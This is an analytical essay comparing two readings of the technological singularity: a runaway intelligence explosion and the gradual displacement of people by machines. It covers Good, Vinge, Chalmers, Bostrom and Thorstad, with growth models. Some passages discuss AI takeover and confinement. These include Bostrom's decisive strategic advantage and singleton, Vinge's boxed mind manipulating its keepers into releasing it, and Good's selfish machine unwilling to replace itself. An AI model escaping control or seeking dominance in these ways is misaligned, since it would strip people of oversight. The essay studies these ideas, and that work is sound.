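# The technological singularity: a single superintelligent event, or people becoming less relevant than their machines?

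## What "the singularity" has meant, and the two readings compared

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, above all artificial intelligence, changes human life so much that past experience is no longer a guide to it. Mathematicians, computer scientists, novelists and philosophers have discussed the idea since the 1950s without agreeing on what it would consist of. In the best-known account, somebody builds a machine that can design better machines, those machines design still better ones, and the process continues until machine intelligence is far above the human level. This runaway process is usually called an intelligence explosion. It is expected to produce a superintelligence, a system, single or collective, that far surpasses the best people in nearly all intellectual work.

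In another account, the transition is gradual displacement. Machines take over people's work, thought and decisions step by step, until what people do matters little to how the world runs. This involves no runaway process, and it could happen without any one machine being a superintelligence.

People use "the singularity" for both readings and for other ideas too. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature and noted that some critics would rather drop the term.

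### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word first turns up in an obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, remembered his friend, one of the century's great mathematicians and a pioneer of computing, and mentioned a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The whole record is one sentence long. It follows directly on von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science, and there are no thinking machines in it. It isn't even clear whose word it was, since Ulam reported what the conversation was about and not who said what. (Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it approaches no limit, not even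 infinity. Whether either meant it that precisely is anyone's guess.)

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he inferred that such a machine could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He did not call the result a singularity.

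The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* is a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. He compared the creation of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into from outside. In a 2001 interview cited in the same entry, Vinge said that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing" as his. Both expected a future that nobody could know in advance, but Vinge thought the cause would be the arrival of something smarter than people, while he read von Neumann as meaning technical progress in general.

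Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership with *The Singularity is Near* (2005), which defined it as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. The singularity had become a period, and its definition no longer included superhuman intelligence, though Kurzweil expects that too. The publisher's summary of his later book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, puts superintelligence in the 2030s and reserves the name "Singularity" for the joining of human brains to AI by 2045. In Vinge's usage, the singularity would come about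 a decade earlier, with the arrival of superintelligence.

### Three schools, and why one can hold without the others

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence who takes a side in the dispute, sorted this material into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

He called one school "accelerating change" and listed Kurzweil among its advocates. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict when developments such as the creation of AI will happen.

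Vinge's "event horizon" school, named after the boundary of a black hole, holds that minds smarter than ours would make a future different in kind from anything people have known. Its stronger claim is that nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict that future at all.

Good and Yudkowsky belong to the "intelligence explosion" school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form, the loop works like a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches physical limits.

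Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to 2099. This would mean predicting what the event-horizon school considers unpredictable. It would also mean assuming today's pace for a period when, according to the explosion school, machines rather than human brains would set the pace.

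Even the core claims don't entail one another, though they do support one another. Technology could keep accelerating for a century with no mind smarter than a person, which is roughly what Ulam's sentence describes. Someone could build a mind smarter than ours that then stops improving because each improvement is harder than the last, and the future would become strange without an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion could still be predictable in some ways, just as a spectator who can't guess a chess program's next move can predict that it will win.

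The philosopher David Chalmers pulled apart two more ideas that people tend to run together. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a smarter one, from a speed explosion, in which each designs a faster one. In his example a machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every successor can repeat the trick. By the calendar the generations then take

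2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so within four years there have been infinitely many generations, and speed and intelligence have both passed every finite level. (Chalmers grants that physics would stop this somewhere. His claim is that the stopping point may lie far above us.)

Without the doubling of speed, each generation in the example lasts two years and raises intelligence by 10%, so intelligence takes a little over seven generations, or between fourteen and fifteen years, to double. Machines still design better machines, as Good described, but intelligence grows by only about 5% a year. Recursion by itself therefore doesn't determine how fast intelligence grows. If speed keeps doubling but the 10% gain is removed, the machines think ever faster without becoming more intelligent. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and doubted how much it resembled true superhumanity. He asked whether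 a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight.

### Four questions that separate the two readings

The three schools do not correspond neatly to the two accounts at the start of this section. None of Sandberg's nine meanings concerns the share of work, or of anything else, that people hold. The nearest is what he called a phase transition, a shift to new forms of organisation, which might include artificial intelligences succeeding humanity. Gradual displacement is therefore a fairly late addition to the word's meanings, though Vinge described parts of it in 1993. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a small elite. He saw these changes as symptoms of an approaching singularity, whereas on the displacement reading they are the singularity.

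Four questions bring out the difference: what the unit is, how fast it goes, what one would measure, and what drives it.

| Question | Intelligence explosion | Gradual displacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | One system, or one project's line of systems | Many systems in many hands |
| Tempo | An event | A process, probably over decades |
| What to measure | Machine capability crossing a threshold | The share of work and decisions left to people |
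| Driver | Machines designing machines | Competition and delegation |

"Competition and delegation" means that a firm hands a task to a machine because the machine is cheaper, its rivals do the same to avoid losing customers, and the process repeats with the next task. Firms decide on each task separately, so nobody decides how much work machines take over in total.

The columns are the typical packages. Their contents come apart quite easily.

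How fast an intelligence explosion happens is a separate question from whether a single system leads it. If several hundred firms and universities ran AI research systems, each system's improvements reached all the others within days, and capability doubled every few weeks, the result would be a very fast intelligence explosion with no single system in front. Sandberg accordingly treated local or global as one choice and fast or slow as another. A single system could also take over slowly. In Sandberg's "linear takeover" model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows by the same amount every year, Y(t) = a + bt, and eventually passes the human level. If a single national planning system improved on that schedule for forty years while ministries handed it one more power each year, it would become the only decision-maker that counts without any runaway growth.

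The pace can vary even when machines do the designing. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three cases: an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion that needs improvements in chip production as well. New chip factories take longer to build than new models take to train, so in a full-stack explosion, construction could limit the speed of Good's loop. In slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) allowed for both a "hard takeoff" that could be over in less than 100 hours and a "soft takeoff" that would last years, and whose beginning and end people might still be arguing about.

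Machine capability and the human share of work and decisions can change separately. A laboratory might own a machine that beats every human expert but use it only to prove theorems. Machines would then have crossed the capability threshold, while the human share would have hardly changed. The human share could also fall without machines crossing that threshold, if mediocre programs came to set most prices, grade most exams and route most deliveries, though none of them could do a competent clerk's whole job.

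The two readings overlap most in their drivers. Laboratories in a race might hand their own research to machines because their rivals are doing so, and competition and delegation would then start the process of machines designing machines. Vinge relied on a similar idea in 1993 when he argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. Evidence of competitive pressure alone therefore does not favor displacement over explosion.

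### Human relevance and how to measure it

Gradual displacement is a claim about human relevance, or how much outcomes depend on people. There are at least four ways to measure this relevance numerically.

One measure of people's relevance is their share of output. The usual proxy for this is the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work. Another is their share of cognitive work, such as calculating, writing, diagnosing and designing. A third is their share of decisions. The last is a thought experiment about what would stop if people stopped taking part.

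The human share of cognitive work can fall even if people do as much of it as before. Suppose people do 100 units of cognitive work a year and machines add 900 units that nobody did before. The human share drops from 100% to 10%, though nobody has lost a job or worked an hour less. Whether people have become less relevant depends on what the new work is. Machines issuing court judgments would reduce people's relevance more than machines running weather simulations.

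Human decisions are hard to count because a person can sign off on a decision without really making it. A loan officer who approves all 500 of a program's recommendations in an afternoon is recorded as having made 500 decisions, but may not have made any of them. The human share of decisions could stay near 100% in official records for years after the real share had collapsed.

Output and indispensability are the measures that can differ most. Farming accounts for a percent or two of national income in many rich countries, but everybody would starve without it. Vinge thought that the computer systems of 1993 would have broken down under their own complexity without the help that administrators gave one another on USENET, a network of discussion groups. Yet that help added almost nothing to national income. Conversely, people might keep high pay in jobs that law or custom reserves for them,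 even though little would change if they stayed at home.

Of the four, the what-would-stop measure seems closest to the ordinary meaning of "relevance". It is also the hardest to observe, since nobody can run the experiment on a whole economy. The labour share is far easier to measure but less informative, partly because it leaves out the influence people have as owners, voters and officials.

### What a definition of the singularity should do

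With so many meanings in circulation, it is fair to ask what would make one better than another. Three tests seem reasonable.

A definition should pick out something that would matter even if nobody had named it. Yudkowsky complained that many proposed definitions of the singularity fail this test. His example was an old definition from the Extropians, a futurist group, who placed the singularity at the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it slows. He asked what makes that moment interesting apart from the definition, and what follows from it. The literal mathematical sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, fails for a different reason. Chalmers distinguished it from other senses as "very strict", and Sandberg found few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible. Sandberg also regretted that the word "singularity" leads readers to dismiss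 the whole subject as unphysical. In 2005 Vinge explained a singularity as a place where some regularity breaks down, and said that nothing there has to become infinite.

Thresholds at the human level also need care under this test. In Sandberg's linear model, nothing special happens to the machines when they pass us, but observers experience a sudden jump because people notice differences between minds much better near their own level than far below it.

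A definition should also let us detect the singularity, preferably before it happens. "The future becomes unpredictable" does badly here, because people have always been poor at predicting the future and it is hard to say what measurement would show that the limit had been crossed. Good's criterion does better, because one can at least set machines and experts the same tasks. Chalmers defined superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which is vivid but provides no test. It also assumes, as he acknowledged, that there is one thing called intelligence on which systems can be compared. Human shares are easier to track over time but have no natural cut-off. If people's part in decisions falls from 90% to 10% over fifty years, any date chosen for "the singularity" in that period is arbitrary.

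A definition should also direct attention to the right dangers and choices, and in practice the two readings differ most on these. If the danger is one machine improving itself, the people to watch are the few who might build it, and the important choices are how to test and contain it before they switch it on. If the danger is displacement, the choices lie with employers, courts, armies and voters, who decide over many years what to hand over to machines and whether they could take it back. Someone watching only for a threshold in a single system could miss a loss of control spread over thousands of purchasing decisions. Someone watching only for displacement has a worse blind spot, because they could miss a self-improving machine that is still in a laboratory and has not yet replaced any workers.

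The speed of the transition matters to this test as much as the unit does. Vinge thought a hard takeoff might be beyond any rational planning, so he put his hopes in a soft one and in research on connecting large numbers of people to computers and networks so they can keep up with events and give advice. This approach makes sense only if the transition lasts long enough for people to carry it out.

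## The intelligence explosion: machines that design better machines

The argument for an intelligence explosion is short, and Good fitted most of it into a few sentences in 1965. The explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, and people would never need to invent anything again. (He attached a condition, which is that the machine has to be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.)

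Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already predicted an "explosion" after which machines would handle all the problems of science and technology and nobody would need to work. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how engineers might build the first such machine. He thought the main problem was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only about the last million, so he reasoned that most of the difficulty lay in the earlier stages. Engineers who could build the lizard could probably build the baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then teach the machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

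Step by step, the argument runs:

1. People can build a machine that far surpasses them at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design a machine better than itself.
4. Each new machine can do the same.
5. So machine intelligence quickly rises far above the human level.

Hardly anyone disputes that designing machines takes intellect. Whether people can build the first machine is an open engineering question, and Good treated it as one. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave us with machines that retrieve information, translate, and write music and poetry that gifted people would find uninspired. But he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. In 1962 he guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build it before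 the century ended. These wrong dates don't refute his argument, which concerns what happens once the machine exists.

Chalmers supplied the further step needed to conclude that a machine could design one better than itself. If people built the first machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design a machine better than any that people could design, including itself.

Even then, a machine that can design a better one may not do so. Good noticed that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He had no comparable answer to the objection that the improvements may not stay large from one generation to the next, and most of the later dispute about speed is about whether they do.

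### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument in 2010 so that an opponent would have to say which part of it fails. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. There will be AI before long, he argued, AI+ soon after that, and AI++ soon after that, unless something prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities. "Before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" meant within decades, so he was claiming much less about dates than Good had. (He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100.)

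Chalmers gave two arguments that human-level AI is possible. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to do it much faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain wouldn't really understand anything or be conscious. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behavior alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would change the world whether or not it was conscious or understood anything.

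The move from AI to AI+ depends on how people get to AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if improving it produces a more intelligent system. Learning algorithms and ordinary programs seem to be extendible. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of an average brain would still have average intelligence, though many fast copies might help people find an extendible method.

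Chalmers used Good's reasoning for the step from AI+ to AI++ and set it out as a mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let δ be the gap in intelligence between it and its creator, measured as a ratio so that the increases can't shrink toward a ceiling. If every machine in the series can create a successor that is more intelligent by at least δ, the series eventually exceeds any given level of intelligence. This requires what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

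Whether machines that design better machines ever reach superintelligence depends on how much each generation improves on the last. Suppose superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation is superintelligent. But suppose the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns. Then machines go on designing better machines for ever, as Good said, but never get more than about 21% above where they started.

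The thesis need only hold for one kind of machine over the 49 generations. Chalmers thought this plausible because quite small differences in ability among people seem to make large differences to what they design. He compared Alan Turing, a founder of computer science who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing important. He also called the thesis the most promising place to attack his argument. In his reply to the article's two dozen or so commentators, he expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on it.

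Chalmers also restated the argument without the word "intelligence". It requires only some capacity that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are proportionately better at making systems with more of it. Programming ability might be one, but an explosion in it would matter mainly within programming unless other abilities rose too. Chalmers thought the ability to do science was more likely to rise with it than the capacity to be happy, and he left open how strong these correlations would be in machines.

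Chalmers called the remaining obstacles defeaters. Some are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People might not want to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or AI+ systems, like Good's selfish machine, might decline to build successors because doing so is not in their interest. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen. But when he raised the question with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

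### The growth equation

One can put the dispute about diminishing returns into a single equation. Let A be the capability of the machines, which we can measure by how much AI research they get through in a year, and suppose that they do all of the research themselves. Then

dA/dt = c × Aᵖ

Here c sets the initial pace, and the exponent p determines how the pace changes as the machines improve. With A = 1 at the start and c = 0.5 a year, the solutions are (1 + t/4)² for p = 0.5, e^(t/2) for p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/4)² for p = 1.5.

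| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | grows without bound |

With p = 1 the growth is exponential, and A doubles every 1.4 years for as long as the equation holds. With p = 0.5 the machines still improve themselves, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With p = 1.5 the growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and A grows without limit as the four-year mark approaches.

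After one year of self-improvement, the three cases are within 14% of each other, so measured AI progress in 2026 is weak evidence for or against a runaway.

The exponent p depends on the returns to research. Let r be the number of times capability doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Since the machines do the research, that total grows at a rate proportional to A, so p = 2 − 1/r. The dividing line, p = 1, corresponds to r = 1, while p = 0.5 corresponds to r = ⅔ and p = 1.5 to r = 2.

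An intelligence explosion can happen even as research gets harder, provided the machines doing the research improve faster than the problems get harder. At r = 1, each doubling of capability takes twice as much research as the one before, but growth doesn't slow down because the machines are by then twice as productive.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same idea as a fraction in *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which intelligence changes equals "optimization power", the design effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further unit of intelligence takes. If the system supplies most of the effort itself, effort rises with intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses a version of his model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

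Machine intelligence can't grow to infinity, because energy is limited, signals can't outrun light, and physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter can do. As the remaining room for improvement runs out, p falls and growth slows. An explosion is therefore a period of growth with p above 1, and its importance depends on how much the machines improve before it ends. If the limits lie far above human intelligence, as Chalmers supposed, they could improve a great deal.

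### The case against sustained growth

Thorstad was willing to grant that machines might approach human intelligence, and that general intelligence is a coherent thing to measure. He disputed only the assumption that growth would stay explosive through many orders of magnitude. He considered this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence from its defenders.

Many things grow explosively for a while and then stop. A famous 1960 paper fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. The curve roughly matched past growth, but extending it into the future was a mistake.

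Thorstad made the same complaint about Chalmers's Turing example. It is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before the easy improvements had been made, and critics of the explosion don't deny that returns can be high at that stage. The example also treats intelligence and the ability to design machines as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. I find both points convincing, and they leave the proportionality thesis without much direct support from Chalmers. But they don't show that the thesis is false. To show that, Thorstad needed evidence that returns fall too fast.

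Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the slow fish near the surface are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research bought more than forty new drugs approved by the US regulator, and by the 2000s it bought less than one. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept pace with Moore's law only by using enormously more labor and capital. Thorstad argued that handing the work to machines wouldn't help, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

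The difficulty does lie in the problem itself, but Bloom's figure still gives a high value of r in the growth equation. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled between 21 and 22 times from 1971 to 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors, so r was roughly 5. If chips had designed chips, and if twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, there could easily have been a runaway even with ideas getting harder to find at this rate.

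That last condition is a strong assumption, and Thorstad disputed it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cited work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modeling. If intelligence rises this slowly with its inputs, explosive growth in intelligence would require inputs to grow absurdly fast.

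Part of this depends on how intelligence is measured. The chess result uses Elo ratings, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady climb in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers had noted that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. This is the reason to measure A by research output, which is the quantity that feeds back. That choice doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, though, because nobody has shown that AI systems' research output rises in proportion to anything that engineers know how to double.

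He also argued that bottlenecks would limit the speedup. If nine-tenths of a process goes infinitely fast but the other tenth stays as it was, the whole process goes only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and one slow stage is enough to hold up the rest. Any research tasks that still need people would have the same effect. Physical limits also apply well before the ultimate ones are reached. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes them overheat.

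### A software-only explosion

One reply is that an explosion may not need new factories. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that AI systems could set one off by improving software alone, on existing chips. Suppose AI systems can do all AI software research, and they find a way to run themselves on half as much computing power. The laboratory can then run twice as many of them on the same chips, which doubles its research staff, and the larger staff looks for the next improvement.

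This also avoids much of the difficulty of measuring intelligence, because it only requires counting how many artificial researchers the chips can run, not deciding what it means for a machine to be twice as intelligent. The explosion then depends on whether r for software is above 1.

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses 1.2 as a middle value for r, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range is extremely wide for a number that affects growth so strongly. In the growth equation, with A = 1 at the start and c = 0.5, r = 0.4 gives a capability of about 2.5 after four years. The middle value gives about 11 after four years and reaches infinity in the twelfth year. At r = 3.6, capability reaches infinity before the end of the third year. If belief is spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, about 58% of it falls above 1, which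 makes a runaway only slightly more likely than not.

Besides r, Davidson and Houlden's own model also includes the initial jump in research speed when a laboratory puts the automated researchers to work. It accounts for a thousand researchers working side by side getting less than a thousand times as much done as one. It also includes an estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, based partly on how efficiently people learn. They concluded that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

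Three years of progress in one would be very important, but it falls some way short of the thousandfold growth in eighteen months in Bostrom's model. The software route also has its own bottleneck, because AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips, and this scenario holds the number of chips fixed. If experiments matter more than thinking time, doubling the number of artificial researchers will produce much less than twice the research.

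Thorstad seems right that nobody has established that there will be a long period of explosive growth. His evidence that ideas get harder to find doesn't rule one out, because researchers could improve faster than ideas get harder to find. The best available estimates differ on which happens faster.

### From "fast" to "single"

The discussion so far concerns speed. The claim that one machine would end up in charge of the world also needs an argument about who benefits from each improvement.

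Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that a single project could go from obscurity to overwhelming power before anyone else caught up. He argued that humans have improved their tools, sciences and institutions for thousands of years but could never redesign their own brains. An AI could redesign itself, so its gains would compound. He cited human evolution as a sign that the returns might be steep, since fairly modest biological differences between our ancestors and those of chimpanzees led to a vast difference in power. He also thought that an AI's improvements to itself might suit only its own design, in which case a rival couldn't simply buy or copy them.

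Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists with a business plan from a company he named UberTool. The company has a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It plans to spend millions on improving them this way, keep the main results to itself, and enter the market once its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson doubted this would work, because he thought improvement comes from a whole economy of innovators. Firms specialize, buy each other's tools and pick up each other's ideas, so a group that shuts itself in has to out-innovate everyone outside. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow far faster than before, but no single farm or factory took it over.

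The two men disagree about this because they disagree about what intelligence mostly consists of. If a few deep insights into design account for most of it, then one team could have them first and get far ahead of the others. If it is mostly a huge stock of particular knowledge and skills, then no team can produce it alone, and everybody trades. The debate did not settle which view is right. Both men argued largely from historical analogies to farming and hominids, which only loosely resemble AI research.

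In the growth equation, a small head start can become a very large lead if p is above 1 and projects keep their improvements secret. Suppose two identical projects share nothing, and one is three months behind the other. With p = 1, the leader always stays about 13% ahead in capability. With p = 0.5, that percentage lead shrinks toward zero. With p = 1.5, the leader begins about 14% ahead, but at 3.95 years it is 36 times as capable as its rival. This lead would never open up if each project's improvements soon reached the other.

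The winner would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. If the winner used it to suppress all competition, the result would be a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top. He thought the outcome would depend on how long the takeoff lasts compared with a front-runner's usual lead over its rivals, which tends to be months or a few years. A takeoff that takes days would probably involve only one project, while one that takes decades would involve many.

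Domination would require a very large advantage. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, reports that he counted abilities such as hacking, technology research or persuasion as "superpowers" only if they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. A large lead may also go unused. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and did not use it to take over the world. Bostrom answered that a government has scruples, internal opponents and doubts about whether it would succeed, and that a superintelligence might have none of these. He may be right, but his answer adds an assumption about the machine's motives that is not part of Good's argument.

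The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't include a step to a single system, because its premises don't limit the number of machines that design better machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who took the prospect seriously, described it as a chain of events leading to "intelligent systems", in the plural, with capabilities far beyond those of humanity as a whole. Chalmers thought that an AI+ with a strong wish to create greater AI+ would make an explosion inevitable if it came first. If it came later, he thought other AI+ systems might hold it in check, so his version also allows for several systems.

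Good was not much concerned with how many machines there would be. He wrote in 1962 that it would be economical for the machines to communicate so that they could act as one, and that if they communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. He wanted there to be only one eventually, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. But he was recommending this outcome, which he would hardly have needed to do if the explosion were bound to produce a single machine.

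## Vinge and Kurzweil: superhuman intelligence by several routes, and merger with machines

Vinge and Kurzweil did more than anyone else to spread the word "singularity". Vinge described several ways it could happen, only one of which was the event people often picture, where a machine in a laboratory wakes up and starts improving itself. Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines. Both men also gave dates that are now close enough to check.

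### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

In 1993, Vinge listed four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up". People might become so closely connected to their computers that they would reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might improve the human brain.

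Only the first of these resembles Good's ultraintelligent machine. A network that became superhumanly intelligent together with its users would consist partly of people, and the last two routes lead to people more intelligent than anyone alive today.

Vinge called the routes that join people to computers and networks intelligence amplification. He thought this was very likely a much easier route than AI, because engineers could add to a working human brain without first finding out how it works. He proposed letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments, and writing decision-support programs that take guidance from their users as well as advising them. He also considered wiring computers into the nervous system. He wrote that a link carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but would require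 placing an enormous web of electrodes very precisely.

Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but admitted he hadn't. Amplification might create "a rather sinister elite", and it would give great power to humans, whose instincts evolved in deadly competition, whereas a mind built from scratch might be gentler.

Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, counted hundreds of thousands of researchers working on the various paths to superhuman intelligence, many of them unaware that they were contributing. He called this breadth of research one of the strongest arguments that the singularity was likely.

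The strength of the argument from several routes depends on whether the routes can succeed or fail independently. Suppose each of the four has a 30% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. But Vinge wrote in 1993 that the first three depended largely on better hardware. In notes written in 2003 and published with a reprint of the paper, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the fourth did too, indirectly. Suppose instead that hardware has a 50% chance of improving enough. If it does, each route has an independent 60% chance of working, and if it doesn't, none of them works. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 49%.

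He had long compared the singularity to the rise of humans among the animals, in which one species far surpassed all the others. By 2010 he thought the closer match might be the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared within a few million years. On this comparison, the singularity would produce many kinds of mind, unless the first to arrive blocked the rest.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

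Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-level mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind, while arguing about whether people could keep such a mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time, so the prisoner can spend years working out "helpful advice" that happens to lead to release. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. That seems too long, since three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of thinking.

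Speed alone is therefore enough to make confinement difficult. But Vinge thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to the world after the singularity, and his description of it is hard to fit to a single machine. He expected a strongly superhuman intelligence to be a "Society of Mind", a phrase he took from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, with some very competent components. These minds could communicate far faster than speech, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. Their number would be a matter of definition, as Good foresaw for his closely communicating machines.

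### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop it

Vinge believed that the singularity would happen if it could, because competition makes any ban on automation self-defeating. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable, so competition would favor whoever built the more dangerous version.

This shows that a rival gains an advantage by breaking a ban, but other countries could still deter it if they could detect the violation and punish it heavily enough to outweigh that advantage. Vinge claimed that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it, but he gave no reason why governments that frightened would fail to watch one another.

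### The essence and the symptoms

Vinge considered superhumanity the essence of the singularity, yet most of the early signs he expected concern ordinary people and their work. He expected the automation of higher-level jobs, the eventual arrival of "true technological unemployment", and the faster spread of radical ideas. He recalled that new ideas took decades to enter the wider culture when he began writing, and in 1993 he estimated the delay at about eighteen months.

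The two readings of the singularity agree as long as the symptoms, such as machines taking over jobs, lead to the essence, which is superhuman intelligence. They disagree if machines take over nearly every job during the 2030s and 2040s and people live on the proceeds, but no machine or network ever becomes more intelligent than a clever person. By Vinge's definition, the singularity would not have happened, and this would be only the glut of technical riches he described. On the displacement reading, it would have happened, because people would have lost most of their part in running the world.

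His definition is also hard to apply to some of his own routes. In 1993 he wrote that if enough everyday objects contained networked computers, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". In *Signs of the Singularity*, Vinge (2008) divided this possibility in two. In the "Internet Scenario", humanity and its networks, computers and databases together become effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In the "Digital Gaia Scenario", the network of tiny processors embedded in objects becomes that effective. He thought Digital Gaia would be hard to deny because the everyday world would become so strange. Under the Internet Scenario, he thought people might still be arguing about whether the singularity had happened. They would probably have to use symptoms as evidence.

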